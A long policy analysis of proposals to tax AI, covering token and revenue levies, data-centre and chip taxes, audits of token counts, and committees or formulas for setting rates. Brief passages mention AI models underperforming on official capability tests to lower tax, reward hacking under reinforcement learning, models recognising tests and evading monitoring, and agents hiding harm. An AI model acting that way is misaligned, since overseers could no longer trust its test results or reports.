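This example uses Anthropic's accounts and assumes that the tokens it processed in the first half of 2026 were worth $20 billion at list prices. With unemployment at 4.5 per cent, the token levy would be $400 million and the revenue levy $489 million, and Anthropic would pay the larger. If unemployment rose to 8 per cent and the formula doubled the rates to 4 per cent for tokens and 6 per cent for revenue (an illustrative assumption that is not in the bill), the levies would be $800 million and $977 million. Anthropic would then pay $977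 million, about a sixth of what it spent on training, research and internal use.

### What the bill would slow

If sellers pass a 3 per cent tax on to customers in full, it delays the use of AI by two days at Anthropic's elasticity of −0.29, or by a week at the −1.1 that Demirer and colleagues found between hosts. The delay is 16 days at −2.5, the elasticity that Bain's figures would imply over a whole year. The tax would start only a year after the bill became law, and at the growth rate Bain found, AI use would grow far more in that year than the tax would later reduce it.

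Casar also intends the tax to change employers' choices. In *Tax AI to Create Jobs* (2026), he objects that a company saves payroll tax when it automates a job, and he calls slower adoption "a feature as much as a bug". But at the starting rate, the AI tax is much smaller than the payroll tax saved. Suppose an employer can replace a worker on $80,000 a year with $20,000 worth of AI. The employer's share of US payroll tax on that salary, at 7.65 per cent, is $6,120, while a 3 per cent tax on the AI is $600. The AI tax would have to be about 31 per cent to cancel the payroll tax saving, and even then the employer would save $60,000 by replacing the worker.

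The effect on capability depends on how much of the tax developers absorb. If Anthropic had paid the $489 million out of its budget for training, research and internal use, that budget would have shrunk by about 8 per cent. If every developer did the same and never replaced the money, capability would be delayed by between 11 days and four weeks, or by less if they borrowed to cover the tax.

In May, Casar wanted to base the tax on tokens and on the computing power used to train and run models, which would have targeted capability more directly. The August bill uses tokens and revenue instead, and training brings in no revenue.

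The bill is at an early stage. It went to the House committees on Education and Workforce and on Ways and Means, according to U.S. Congress' *AI Tax and Work Protection Act* (2026). PolicyRisk lists one further co-sponsor, Ro Khanna, and no votes. If the bill doesn't pass before the present Congress ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. In September Mark Kelly, a Democrat from Arizona, introduced a rival bill in the Senate that combines an AI usage tax with a 50 per cent tax on excess profits, according to CBS News' *As AI layoff fears mount, lawmakers weigh a bigger safety net*.

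### Amodei's levy and Wyden's data-centre tax

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has suggested a 3 per cent tax on revenue from model use, which the government would redistribute. Osmonbekov (2026), in *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs*, reports that he called it a "reasonable solution to the problem", though not in his economic interest. It would cost Anthropic $489 million, the same as the Casar bill at its starting rate. Unlike the bill, it has no token levy as a backstop and is not linked to unemployment. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI answered when Osmonbekov asked whether they support the taxes now under discussion. Gabriel Weinberg, the founder of the search company DuckDuckGo, said his company would be willing to pay 10 per cent on its token use.

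Senator Ron Wyden, a Democrat from Oregon, would levy the tax further up the supply chain, on the operators of data centres in the United States. A white paper published in August describes a gross receipts tax (Senate Finance Committee, 2026). Wyden wanted a low single-digit rate at that point, according to *Wyden proposes new taxes on data centers* (Becker, 2026). He released the draft text on 23 October (Senate Finance Committee, *Amid AI Boom, Wyden Unveils Proposals to Ensure Wage Security*, 2026). The draft leaves the rate "to be determined", with a higher one for data centres that serve hyperscalers, the largest cloud companies, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's *The Outlook For Data Center Tax Policy In The 120th Congress* (2026). Another Democratic senator, Ruben Gallego, proposes 10 per cent.

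AI developers also rent data centres for research, so this tax would reach their experiments too. The table applies each proposal to Anthropic's figures for the first half of 2026. It assumes a 3 per cent rate for Wyden's tax. For both data-centre taxes, it also assumes that all of Anthropic's $8.95 billion of compute and infrastructure spending went to American operators, who passed on the whole tax. The real sums would probably be lower.

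| Proposal | What it taxes | Rate | Cost to Anthropic | Part that falls on training, research and internal use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Casar bill, starting rate | AI revenue | 3% | $489m | None |
| Amodei | Revenue from model use | 3% | $489m | None |
| Wyden | Data-centre receipts | 3% | $269m | $178m |
| Gallego | Data-centre receipts | 10% | $895m | $593m |

Wyden's tax costs Anthropic less than Amodei's but slows capability more, though still not by much. If effective compute doubles every 2.9 months and e is 1, a 3 per cent rate delays capability by about four days and Gallego's 10 per cent rate by 12 days.

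Companies that own their data centres pose the same valuation problem as affiliated sales. Google, for example, doesn't bill itself for the machines it uses to train Gemini, so there is no price to tax. Unless the tax office estimates what an outside customer would have paid, the tax raises costs only for developers that rent their machines.

The Cato Institute's *Senator Wyden’s Data Center Tax Bill Mistakes REITs for an AI Subsidy* warns that even a low single-digit rate could push the total tax on data centres above 100 per cent of profits in some parts of the country, because other taxes already take much of the profit and the new one is charged without deducting costs. Operators would bear less of the tax if they could raise their rents. But while capacity is scarce, rents are presumably already as high as customers will pay, so operators would bear most of it at first. Existing data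 centres would keep running, and the slowdown would come later, as operators built fewer new ones.

Wyden's package would also end several tax breaks, and the law firm Akin thinks this part has better prospects. The most important is bonus depreciation, which lets a company deduct the full cost of equipment in the year it buys it. On $1 billion of servers, a profitable company that pays 21 per cent corporate tax saves $210 million at once. If it had to spread the deduction evenly over five years, it would save $42 million a year. At an interest rate of 8 per cent, the wait costs about $29 million, so ending the tax break would have roughly the same effect on a profitable buyer as a 3 per cent tax on servers. A company without taxable profits would lose much less.

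Akin's *Why New Data Center Taxes May Be Closer Than You Think* (2026) explains the politics. Wyden will chair the Senate Finance Committee from 2027, but Democrats will need four or five Republican votes to overcome a filibuster. The Republican senators Bernie Moreno and Josh Hawley have already introduced bills against data-centre tax incentives, whereas the excise tax may be too ambitious to pass soon. Senator Elizabeth Warren would instead charge large AI data centres a fee on the electricity they use.

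### What a token tax counts

A token tax can be a percentage of the bill or a fixed sum per token, and Irwin and colleagues choose the percentage. Only companies above a certain revenue would pay, and the tax would apply only to final consumption, so a chatbot that one business sells to another would be exempt. The exemption prevents tax from accumulating at each sale along the supply chain and avoids discouraging investment in AI.

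This design taxes the wrong customers if the goal is to slow job losses. A person who asks a chatbot for a recipe would pay the tax, but an insurer that replaces its claims staff with AI would not, because the insurer uses the AI to produce something else. Casar proposed nearly the opposite in his May article, with a higher rate for large corporations than for individual users.

A fixed sum per token would be easier to compute but easier to avoid, because tokens, unlike litres of petrol, have no standard size. Each AI company defines its own tokens and can change the definition. Wamhoff and colleagues note that the same prompt can produce different token counts in ChatGPT, Claude and Grok. Counts also vary by language, so people could pay different amounts of tax for the same sentence in English and in Greek.

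Suppose the tax is $1 per million tokens and a provider charges $10 per million. If the provider redesigns its tokens so that the same text needs half as many, and doubles the price of each, customers still pay $10 for that text, but the government receives 50 cents instead of $1. Under a 10 per cent tax on revenue, it would still have received $1. A broad legal definition of tokens won't solve this problem, because a company can always make its units larger. The Casar bill, for example, defines tokens as discrete units of data, according to Leddy's *Experts unpack proliferating AI tax proposals*. Irwin and colleagues do not worry much about companies using fewer tokens, since they expect this to save energy.

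A percentage tax on tokens gives companies a reason to shift part of their price to other services. A provider that sells a customer $100 of tokens and $100 of technical support can bill the same $200 as $20 of tokens and $180 of support, which cuts a 10 per cent token tax from $10 to $2. The Casar bill's use of fair market value is meant for such cases, but the tax office then needs to know how many tokens the customer used and what they would have cost elsewhere.

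A fixed sum per token does have one advantage for anyone who wants a lasting slowdown. The delay keeps growing only if the effective tax rate keeps rising, and with a fixed sum that rate rises as token prices fall, without a new law.

### Auditing the count

A dishonest company has reason to overstate its token count to customers and understate it to the tax office. Irwin and colleagues describe several ways to cheat. The same text can be divided into tokens in more than one valid way, so a company can report the lowest count. It can also run a cheaper model than the one the customer ordered. Reasoning models give it another way to misreport, because they generate long working notes before they answer, and customers often can't see these notes. An outsider who sees only the question and the answer can't tell whether the notes ran to 500 tokens or 50,000.

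The proposed audit has three stages, each used only if the one before it fails. The cloud companies that own the machines would carry it out and tell the government how much tax is due.

1. **Checks from outside.** The cloud company compares the developer's reported tokens with its own records. Cloud companies already record how much computation a customer uses and whether it is for training or inference, and the law would require them to record token use as well. They would not need to see how the model works. Researchers would still have to find ways to estimate hidden reasoning and to confirm which model produced an answer, perhaps with watermarks in the text or with secure hardware that records the count.
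2. **Standard rates.** If the count can't be verified, the developer pays according to the average number of tokens for that type of model and language. An independent commission would keep the averages up to date.
3. **Inspection inside the company.** If that fails too, the developer has to show auditors how the model generates its output, so that they can count the tokens themselves. Developers would resist this because it exposes trade secrets, and Irwin and colleagues keep it as a last resort.

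The second stage borrows from Norway's petroleum tax. Norwegian oil companies often sold crude to their own affiliates and could reduce their tax by setting a low price. The state therefore taxes oil at a norm price, an official estimate of what independent buyers would have paid. This works for oil because barrels are easy to count and have a world market price. With AI, the number of tokens is in doubt, and it varies enormously. A quick question may take a few hundred tokens, while a programming agent can use millions on one job. If the standard is 5,000 tokens per request, a company whose agents use 500,000 could report a little over 5,000 and avoid about 99 per cent of the tax. Separate standards for each kind of task would narrow the gap, but auditors would then have to check which kind of task each request involved.

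The first stage also relies on the cloud company being independent of the developer, but Google is both a cloud company and a developer. Irwin and colleagues would apply the same duties to a combined company, which would then audit itself. Companies that run models on their own hardware have no cloud provider to check them.

Irwin and colleagues acknowledge that the first two stages are unsolved problems, so for now an audit would require inspection inside the company. This is a strong argument for taxing revenue, because ordinary auditors can compare a developer's reported sales with its invoices and bank accounts. No one has to count tokens unless the company gives them away or bundles them. Even the token tax that Irwin and colleagues propose could rely mostly on these records, because it is a percentage of the bill.

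### Taxing only the more capable models

Every tax so far applies the same percentage to a simple translation tool and to the most powerful model on the market. felipecalerof argues that this fits the harms poorly, because misalignment and catastrophic misuse come mainly from more capable models, not from wider use of weak ones. A flat token tax, like a compute tax, also treats AI that helps workers the same as AI that replaces them. He therefore proposes a deployment tax that rises with a model's capability, and recommends it specifically for slowing job losses. For catastrophic risk, he would restrict research compute instead.

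The proposal rests on the assumption that more powerful systems tend to replace workers and weaker ones tend to assist them. felipecalerof isn't sure of this, since automation also creates new tasks, and he would adjust the tax to fit the evidence. If job losses turn out to depend on the amount of AI that companies use rather than on how capable it is, he would switch to a flat rate. If even very capable models don't displace workers, he would not tax deployment at all.

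A tax on capable models can change behaviour more than a flat tax at the same rate, because customers can avoid it by choosing a weaker model. Suppose the rate is 10 per cent for today's best models, 50 per cent for the next generation and 200 per cent for the one after. With Lisk's elasticity for a single product and Bain's growth rate for token use, the tax would delay use by 16 days, about two months and six months respectively. Those figures are somewhat high, because switching from one top model to another wouldn't avoid the tax. If customers couldn't switch to weaker models either, the 50 per cent rate would delay use by only about nine days. The schedule would also delay use of more capable systems for longer without anyone having to raise the rates.

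A fixed tax per token would instead push customers toward the most capable models by making those models relatively cheaper. A tax of $1 per million tokens would add 100 per cent to the price of a model that costs $1 per million, but less than 7 per cent to the price of one that costs $15.

Besides open-weight models, which limit how high the rate can go, the main obstacle is measuring capability. felipecalerof calls the computation used per query an imperfect measure. A small model that works on a problem for an hour may use more computation than a far better model that solves it in a minute. Algorithms also improve, so models of the same capability need less computation every year, and under a threshold in FLOP, more powerful systems would gradually qualify for the low rate.

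Test scores measure capability more directly, but a developer that pays more tax for a higher score has a reason to make its model do badly on the official test. The score also depends on how long the model is allowed to think and which tools it has, and developers sell the same model with different settings. An auditor would have to decide which version to test and confirm that customers were getting that version. Companies would then swap models in the opposite direction, reporting a powerful model as a weak one.

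Because the tax would apply to the newest and most profitable products, it would probably take more from research budgets than a flat tax that raised the same sum from all models. But a developer would owe nothing on a model kept for its own research. A high enough rate could lead companies to withhold their best systems from customers while using them to build the next ones, which would slow job losses much more than it slowed progress in AI capabilities.

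## Letting a committee or a formula set the rate

A tax rate written into law stays the same until Congress passes another law. That suits a tax meant to raise money, but a lasting slowdown needs a rate that keeps rising, and nobody can calculate in advance how fast it should rise. Congress could instead let an expert committee set the rate, or tie it to a statistic such as unemployment.

Avi-Yonah told Transformer in *Why we need to think about taxing AI* that a government can adjust a tax more easily than it can adjust direct regulation. *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI* (2026) models an economy in which AI competes with some workers and makes others more productive. It calculates the tax on the workers who become more productive that would keep the competing workers' wages at their original level. That tax depends on how productive AI is, so the rate has to change as AI improves.

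### A central bank for AI

The obvious model for a rate-setting committee is the Federal Reserve, the US central bank. Congress sets its goals, chiefly stable prices and maximum employment, and leaves interest rates to a committee of twelve. The committee meets eight times a year, announces its decision and reasons the same day, and publishes minutes three weeks later. The Fed's governors serve 14-year terms, which makes it hard for a president to replace them for refusing to cut rates before an election.

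A committee for AI would need a goal of its own. Congress might, for example, tell it to let AI's share of the economy grow by half a percentage point each year. At that pace, the share would take 96 years to rise from 2 per cent to 50 per cent, compared with less than five years if it doubled annually.

In *AI Deceleration (or Acceleration) by Taxation*, Choi and Connell propose that an independent labour-market body set the rate of a national sales tax on AI use. felipecalerof thinks a central body would have to decide how much to slow AI deployment and when to stop.

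A bill that Senator Bernie Sanders introduced in June 2026 would take half the stock of AI companies with gross receipts of at least $200 million and put a new commission in charge of it. The seven commissioners would serve five-year terms, and no more than four could come from one party, according to Reason's *Bernie Sanders Proposes AI Tax To Give Everyone $1,000 a Month* (2026). The New Republic's *Bernie Sanders Unveils Plan for Public Ownership of AI* adds that the Senate would confirm them. The commission would vote the government's shares but would not set a tax rate. The bill does delegate one term of the tax to the Commerce secretary. Developing or selling a model counts as an AI service only if its training used more than a certain amount of computing power, and Thomson Reuters reports that the secretary would adjust that threshold every year.

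### Two quarters of a simple rule

Suppose Congress wants AI use to grow by no more than 40 per cent a quarter. At the rate Bain found, token use grows by 53 per cent a quarter. Under a simple rule, the committee raises the tax by one percentage point for each point of growth above the target and lowers it by one for each point below. The tax starts at 3 per cent of the seller's price, customers pay all of it, and the elasticity of demand is −0.5.

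In the first quarter, growth is 13 points too high, so the committee raises the tax from 3 to 16 per cent. Customers now pay about 12.6 per cent more than they would have, which reduces their use by about 6 per cent. Growth in the second quarter is therefore 44 per cent, and the committee raises the tax by another four points, to 20 per cent.

The tax seems to be working, but growth rises back to 51 per cent in the following quarter, because each increase lowers use only once and the second one was small. To hold growth at 40 per cent, the committee would have to raise the taxed price by about a fifth every quarter relative to the untaxed price. The tax would then rise from 3 per cent to about 111 per cent within a year.

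The committee also doesn't know how sensitive customers are to price (the elasticity). The table shows what happens after the same first increase, to 16 per cent, if that sensitivity is higher or lower.

| Elasticity | Growth in the second quarter | Tax after the second meeting |
|---|---|---|
| −0.1 | 51% | 27% |
| −0.5 | 44% | 20% |
| −1.1 | 34% | 10% |

In principle, the committee could estimate the elasticity from the second quarter's growth, but a popular new model could add ten points of growth that quarter and hide the tax's effect.

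The problem gets worse if the figures arrive a quarter late, because the committee still sees 53 per cent growth at its second meeting and raises the tax to 29 per cent instead of 20. The Fed also works with old figures, but the US economy grows by roughly 2 per cent a year, so a quarter-old figure for its size is off by about half a per cent. In this example, AI use would already be about 50 per cent larger than the latest figure.

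### What the committee could steer by

Voters understand the unemployment rate, and AI companies can't easily manipulate it. But it also rises in ordinary recessions, and a schedule like the one in the House bill would then raise companies' costs at a bad time, even if AI had nothing to do with the layoffs. The unemployment rate could also miss the move into worse jobs that Johnson expects, since a paralegal who becomes a delivery driver isn't unemployed.

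Choi and Connell would avoid the first problem by counting only unemployment that AI causes. That would require estimating how many people would have jobs without AI. Korinek and Lockwood, writing for Brookings, say it is not yet clear how much AI has contributed to weak job figures. *The AI Layoff Trap* (2026) proposes a tax on each automated task, which would require data on how much every firm automates. Firms' records of AI purchases may make this easier to observe.

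Real wages (wages adjusted for inflation) would reflect the paralegal's loss, but the average can rise when lower-paid workers lose their jobs. Suppose 50 workers earn $40,000 and 50 earn $80,000, for an average of $60,000. If AI replaces ten of the lower-paid workers, the average for those still employed rises to about $62,200. A committee that followed the average would cut the tax just after the layoffs. It would do better to track the same people's earnings over time, including those who have lost their jobs.

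Economists disagree about whether workers' share of national income has fallen over the long run. Korinek and Lockwood say it has. The Cato Institute's *The AI Tax Movement Is Built on a Myth* puts it at around 70 per cent for almost a century and says that real wages have risen by more than 40 per cent since the 1990s. A measure of relative wages might avoid part of this dispute. Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026), in *Workers’ Incentives and the Optimal Taxation of AI*, find that a tax on AI becomes desirable once AI pushes wages for cognitive work down relative to wages for manual work. General inflation doesn't affect the ratio between the two, but a building boom would, by raising manual wages.

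AI companies' revenue is easier to audit, but falling prices hide part of the growth in use. In Bain's figures, spending on tokens grew about 2.75-fold while token use grew 5.5-fold. Computing power doesn't reflect improvements in algorithms. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10^26 FLOP to train (Kaplan 2026, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*). A committee that watched only for larger training runs would have missed these models.

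A committee that wants to slow capability would need to measure capability itself. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, estimates their time horizons in hours of skilled human work. Its best estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was 12 hours, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours, according to *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026). The model had solved some of the hardest tasks in the test, so METR had little evidence of where its limit was. METR has since added harder tasks, and *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) finds that time horizons double about every 3.6 months. At that pace, the gap between 5 and 66 hours represents about 13 months of progress, so a committee couldn't tell from such an interval whether a model was on schedule or a year ahead.

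The developers have better data. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that they report how much of their research AI performs, how well people oversee AI agents and how they divide their compute. Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26 per cent of its research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1 per cent in February, but its own models did the rating, so a tax tied to that figure would depend on the company's assessment of itself.

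Outside assessors can get access to a company's evidence without being able to publish what they learn. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers. Congress could give a tax committee the power to demand such evidence. But if the committee had to keep it secret, it couldn't explain its decisions as fully as a central bank does.

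### Perplexity as a yardstick

On 22 November 2026, in OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed a common measure of progress. During pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, a model learns to predict the next token in a huge body of text. Perplexity measures how poorly it predicts text it has not seen, so lower is better. OpenAI reports the logarithm of perplexity, called the loss. With natural logarithms, a model that always gave the correct token a probability of one half would have a loss of 0.69.

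On OpenAI's own code, GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. A model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities between 0.68 and 0.70 but doesn't know what they will be. He wants developers to agree on a limit, based on perplexity and other measurements, and not to pass it until they have better ways to understand and monitor AI, such as a successor to the current practice of reading a model's written reasoning.

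OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, also called for limits on how capable AI becomes relative to people, in the company's *People must remain in control of the future*. But Pachocki named no first limit or date, as PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* points out. International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* reports, citing Reuters, that the proposal doesn't settle who would verify that developers had reached the safety milestone.

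Pachocki proposed a voluntary limit, but a committee could base a tax on the same figure. The committee might add ten percentage points to the rate for every 0.01 that a model's loss falls below 0.76. Unlike a tax on training compute, this tax would still apply to a developer that reached the same loss with fewer chips.

Kaplan replied on 4 December with Anthropic's own loss figures. He values loss as a research tool and wants to work with OpenAI on shared measures, but he objects to using loss alone as a limit. Loss leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for succeeding. The Chinese technology site IT之家 reports in *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* that his comparison uses Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's capability index.

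| OpenAI model | Loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A tax on models with a loss below 0.89 would apply to GPT-4.5 but exempt o3, which scores 12 points higher. The rate would also have stayed the same through years of rapid progress. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thezvi observes that pretraining barely improved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. Apart from the larger GPT-4.5, nearly all of OpenAI's gains in that period came from later stages of training.

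Kaplan's second objection is that developers could manipulate the measure once something depended on it. An easy way would be to change how the model divides text into tokens. If a passage has 1,000 tokens and the loss is 0.76 per token, the total loss is 760. If the developer redesigns the tokens so that the same passage has 800, and the model predicts the whole passage equally well, the loss per token rises to 0.95. The model now scores worse than GPT-4. Measuring the loss per character would prevent this trick. But companies would still have to test their models on the same text, and because each trains on a different mixture of data, one model may have seen far more of that kind of text than another.

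The most important safety objection is that a limit on pretraining could push developers towards more reinforcement learning. If the rewards are badly designed, a model may learn to maximise its score instead of doing the task. Anthropic's larger models also score lower for misaligned behaviour in its automated tests, from 3.19 for Haiku 5.5 down to 2.67 for Fable 5.2. A tax on pretraining might therefore discourage developers from building models that behave better, though Kaplan warns that models are also getting better at recognising tests.

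He would combine capability tests on finished models with direct tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, and add outside auditors who work inside the company. This combination would be harder to manipulate than a single number, but a tax committee would have to decide how much weight to give each result.

### Taxing when wages fall, subsidising when they rise

Choi, of Washington University, and Connell, of the University of Wisconsin, start from the disagreement among the heads of the leading AI companies over whether AI will replace workers or make them more productive. A fixed AI tax is a bet that AI will replace workers, and a fixed tax break for AI hardware is a bet that it will make them more productive. Using an extended version of a leading macroeconomic model of automation, they find that either policy causes large welfare losses if the bet is wrong.

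They propose a rule that taxes automation when real wages fall and subsidises it when they rise. It is the only policy they compare that improves welfare both when AI replaces workers and when it helps them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a fixed tax gains 2 if AI replaces workers and loses 3 if AI helps them. The adaptive rule gains 1.5 either way, because it reacts late and misses part of the benefit. A government should then choose the fixed tax only if it is more than 90 per cent sure that AI replaces workers.

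To put the rule into practice, Choi and Connell would first tax labour and capital equally. The labour-market body would then adjust the sales tax on AI use, and the rate could go below zero. If the rule were four points of tax for each 1 per cent change in real wages, a 0.5 per cent fall in wages would mean a 2 per cent tax. A company that spent $1 million on AI that quarter would owe $20,000. If wages rose by 1 per cent the next quarter, the company would receive $40,000 on the same spending.

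*The AI Layoff Trap* cites earlier research that also supports letting the rate fall. In that research, the best tax on robots declines to zero because displaced workers eventually retire and younger ones choose their occupations knowing what machines can do.

Choi and Connell believe that people who want to slow AI and people who want to speed it up should both commit to their rule before they know what will happen to wages. That is plausible for people mainly concerned about work, but the rule could make things worse for those who fear a catastrophe. If AI makes workers more productive and wages rise for ten years, the government will subsidise AI for ten years, and the additional sales will help pay for more powerful models, even though rising wages are no evidence that those models are safe.

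### Lobbying and early buying

When a central bank raises interest rates, borrowers lose and savers gain, so the bank faces pressure from both sides. An AI tax would fall on a few large companies, while its benefits would be spread thinly over everyone else. Each percentage point of tax on revenue would have cost Anthropic $163 million in the first half of 2026, so even a small chance of a lower rate would justify a large lobbying budget. The companies also employ many of the people who understand the technology. The Sanders bill would reserve one seat on its commission for an expert in the AI industry.

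Firms may also buy early if they expect an increase. Suppose a company spends $1 million a month on AI and expects the tax to rise from 3 to 16 per cent. Paying for a year in advance at the old rate saves it $1.56 million in tax and costs about $480,000 in interest at 8 per cent, for a net saving of more than $1 million. The government could prevent this by charging the tax when customers use the tokens instead of when they pay for them, but a developer could still rush to finish a large training run before a tax on research compute goes up.

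Central banks usually signal their plans because investors and borrowers react badly to surprises. If a committee setting an AI tax did the same, companies would have time to act before a rate increase, but secrecy would make it harder for customers to plan.

### Discretion or automatic triggers

felipecalerof worries that a central body would decide too slowly, and suggests automatic circuit breakers that apply the brake when a measure crosses a threshold. For job losses, the trigger could be unemployment together with measures specific to AI. For an acceleration in which AI rapidly improves its own software, he would combine how much AI raises researchers' productivity, the share of compute that goes to AI doing internal research, and the growth of capability scores.

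An automatic trigger changes the tax rate as soon as the data arrive, and there is no committee to lobby between meetings. But its designers have to choose the right measure years ahead, and developers will try to keep their models just below any threshold. Raising the tax gradually with a capability score would remove that incentive, though an error in the score would still cause an error in the rate.

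felipecalerof's other suggestion is a path set in advance, which the government follows unless someone overrides it. The rate might rise by five points every quarter unless two thirds of a committee vote to stop it. Companies would then have to win a vote to avoid an increase, whereas under full discretion they could win by delaying a decision. The committee could still act if the path turned out to be badly wrong. This seems better than either pure discretion or a pure formula for a slowdown, because the rate has to keep rising and every single increase will have opponents.

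Central banking has a similar dispute over discretion. Kevin Warsh, the new chairman of the Federal Reserve, has set up five task forces to review how it works. *A Reform Roadmap for the Fed's Task Forces* (Kedia, 2026) argues that the review should limit the Fed's discretion. A new committee setting the AI tax rate would face stronger objections to its use of judgement in its first year, because it would lack the Fed's century of experience.

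felipecalerof sees a case for starting early with a weak brake, since a small tax is easier to pass and the government could raise it later. He also gives the opposite argument, that a government with the power to slow AI may use it when another policy would work better.

### Harm scores and citizens' assemblies

In an interview with Michigan Law, Avi-Yonah proposes a separate tax rate for each AI agent. An agent would have a limited legal personality and its own bank account, and its owner would instruct it to maximise the balance by lawful means. The government or an independent non-profit would score the harm the agent causes, and a worse score would mean a higher tax. If the rate were 10 per cent with a good score and 40 per cent with a bad one, an agent that earned $1 million would keep $300,000 more with the good score.

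This would steer AI's behaviour without slowing its spread, since a harmless agent could grow while paying the low rate. An agent could also increase its balance as much by concealing harm as by avoiding it. Avi-Yonah is most worried about who sets the scores, and would prefer an outside agency to the tax authority.

A citizens' assembly of ordinary people chosen by lot could also make the decision. The political theorist Hélène Landemore argued for one in the magazine *Noema* in September 2026. Members would not face re-election or have careers in the industry, so they would be harder to lobby. But they would need weeks of briefing before they could judge a capability test, so an assembly seems better suited to choosing the goal, such as how quickly AI may replace jobs, than to setting a rate every quarter.

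### Whether Congress may hand over the rate

The US Constitution gives Congress the power to tax. Congress may let someone else set a rate if it supplies an "intelligible principle", a standard that guides and limits the choice. The phrase comes from a 1928 case in which the Supreme Court upheld a law that let the president raise or lower tariffs by up to half to offset differences in production costs at home and abroad.

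The Federal Communications Commission already sets a charge much like a quarterly revenue tax. Telecommunications companies pay a percentage of their interstate and international revenue into a fund that subsidises phone and internet service, and the commission resets the percentage every quarter. In 2025 it exceeded a third. Opponents argued that Congress had given away its power to tax, but six of the nine justices upheld the system in *FCC v. Consumers' Research* in June 2025. They declined to apply a stricter test to taxes than to other delegated powers, and did not require Congress to set a maximum rate.

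The ruling did rely on a limit in the law, which allows the agency to collect only enough to support the services that Congress described. A tax meant to slow AI has no such limit, because it isn't meant to cover a cost. The tax would be more likely to survive a legal challenge if Congress named the harm, the target and the evidence the committee must consider. A maximum rate would also help, although the committee might reach it and still need to raise the tax further to slow AI.

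In *Learning Resources v. Trump*, decided in February 2026, six justices held that a 1977 law allowing the president to "regulate" imports in an emergency does not authorise tariffs. The decision was about what Congress had delegated, and it left Congress free to delegate the power to set a tax rate. But Congress would have to grant that power explicitly, so a president couldn't create an AI tax committee by reinterpreting an old emergency law.

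Choi and Connell's negative rate would also need an appropriation from Congress, because the Treasury can't pay out money without one. A permanent appropriation, like those that fund refundable tax credits, would be enough.

Congress may find it harder to protect a committee's members from dismissal than to let the committee set the rate. In May 2025 the Supreme Court let the president keep dismissed members of two federal agencies that handle employment disputes out of office while they challenged their removal, and it described the Federal Reserve as a special case. A new AI tax committee couldn't count on being treated like the Federal Reserve.

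## Taxes on chips and on computation

A tax on computing power applies to a developer's own experiments and training runs, which a tax on customers does not. The government can collect it once when a company buys a chip, every year while the company owns the chip, or for each operation the chip performs. But chips are now so scarce and profitable that even a fairly high worldwide tax would probably not reduce the number made at first, and would mostly reduce the makers' profits instead.

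### Buying, owning and running a chip

Suppose an AI chip costs $30,000 and lasts five years. A 20 per cent sales tax would add a one-time $6,000. An ownership tax of $1,200 a year would total the same over the chip's life. If the chip runs at 40 per cent of an H100's top speed, it performs about 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP a year, so a use tax of $95 per 10^21 FLOP would also cost about $1,200 a year.

| | Sales tax | Ownership tax | Use tax |
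|---|---|---|---|
| Who sends the money | Chip maker or importer | Cloud company or other owner | AI developer, or the cloud company on its behalf |
| What someone must measure | Price or rated performance of each chip sold | Who owns which chips, and their rated performance | Operations performed, or hours run |
| Chips already installed | Exempt | Taxed | Taxed when they run |
| Easy ways to pay less | Buy early, keep old chips longer | Scrap old chips sooner | Use fewer operations |

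The sales tax is the easiest to run, because a handful of companies sell nearly all AI chips. It exempts the chips already in data centres, but that exemption soon stops mattering if the industry grows fast. If total computing power triples every year, today's chips will provide a third of it in a year and a ninth in two. A bigger problem is that buyers will rush to order before the tax starts.

An ownership tax applies to both old and new chips, though a government can exempt the old ones. Senator Wyden's data-centre tax would exempt the share of most companies' assets built before 2024, according to Nextgov's *Senate Finance panel’s top Dem proposes excise tax on new data centers* (2026). The largest companies would not get this exemption.

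Under a tax on owning chips, the owner owes the same amount whether a chip is busy or idle, and so has a reason to keep it running or rent it out. Faivre and Cen describe a similar rule for electricity in Ohio, where large data centres must pay for at least 85 per cent of the power capacity they have reserved, for up to 12 years, even if they use less. A tax on use, by contrast, discourages owners from running their chips. If it is high enough to leave chips idle, they will be ready to run on the day the government repeals it.

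Only the use tax can have different rates for training and for serving customers. Because the same chip can do both jobs, the other two taxes slow the use of AI and the growth of its capabilities together. National Law Review expects the developer to pay a use tax and points out that it may be unclear which country should collect it. The developer, the data centre and the cloud company can all be in different countries.

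Korinek and Lockwood (2026) consider an ownership tax only a second choice for raising revenue, because it discourages investment. The economist Brian Albrecht objects more strongly in *A compute tax is a REALLY dumb idea* (2026), arguing that a compute tax would raise the cost of everything that uses computing, including drug discovery, weather forecasting and fraud detection. He accepts that it would slow automation, but objects to that aim and to the side effects.

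### A fixed sum per unit of computing

As computing gets cheaper, a percentage tax on it shrinks, but a fixed tax per unit does not. The table compares a fixed tax of 20 per unit with a 20 per cent tax, for a unit of computing that costs 100 today and gets 30 per cent cheaper every year. It assumes that buyers pay the whole tax in both cases.

| Year | Price before tax | Price with a fixed tax of 20 | Tax as a share of that price | Price with a 20% tax |
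|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 120 | 17% | 120 |
| 1 | 70 | 90 | 22% | 84 |
| 2 | 49 | 69 | 29% | 59 |
| 3 | 34 | 54 | 37% | 41 |
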